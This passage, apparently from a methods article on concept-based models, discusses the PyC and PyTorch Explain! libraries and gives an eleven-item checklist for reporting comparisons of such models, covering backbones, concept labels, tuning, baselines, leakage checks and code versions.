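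PyC has several features that make it easier to control a comparison. Its *CelebADataModule* accepts a random seed and a backbone for computing image features in advance, so several designs can use the same frozen features. According to PyC's source code, the CUB loader builds on code by Koh and colleagues and by the CEM's designers. This makes it easier to process the labels the same way as in earlier papers, but it doesn't fix the weaknesses of class-level labels.

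In mid-2026, PyC's *pytorch-concepts* package was still an alpha release (version 1.0.0a1), and according to its documentation the interface for building probabilistic models might change, so anyone using it should record the exact version. The DCR is available in a separate library, *PyTorch, Explain!*, so a comparison that includes it may need code from both. Before comparing designs, researchers should check that each implementation reproduces a published result. Whichever library they use, they still have to choose the tuning budget, the loss weight and the labels.

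### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares concept-based models should report:

1. the backbone, its starting weights, the image processing, and whether training changed the backbone;
2. the concept list, the source of the labels, and whether they are class-level or image-level;
3. the search ranges, the number of trials and the chosen settings for every design, including the baselines;
4. the loss weight, whether the concept loss is a total or an average, and the rule for choosing between task and concept accuracy;
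5. results for the black box, the true-concept baseline, the most common concept values and irrelevant concepts;
6. how accurately a separate classifier can predict the label from the frozen concept scores, which Saralajew and colleagues recommend as a check for information that bypasses them;
7. the rule for choosing and applying corrections;
8. the number of runs, including failures, and the meaning of every "±";
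9. results for each dataset separately, with average ranks only as a supplement;
10. training and prediction time in seconds on named hardware, so that readers can draw a Pareto front;
11. the code and the exact version of any library.
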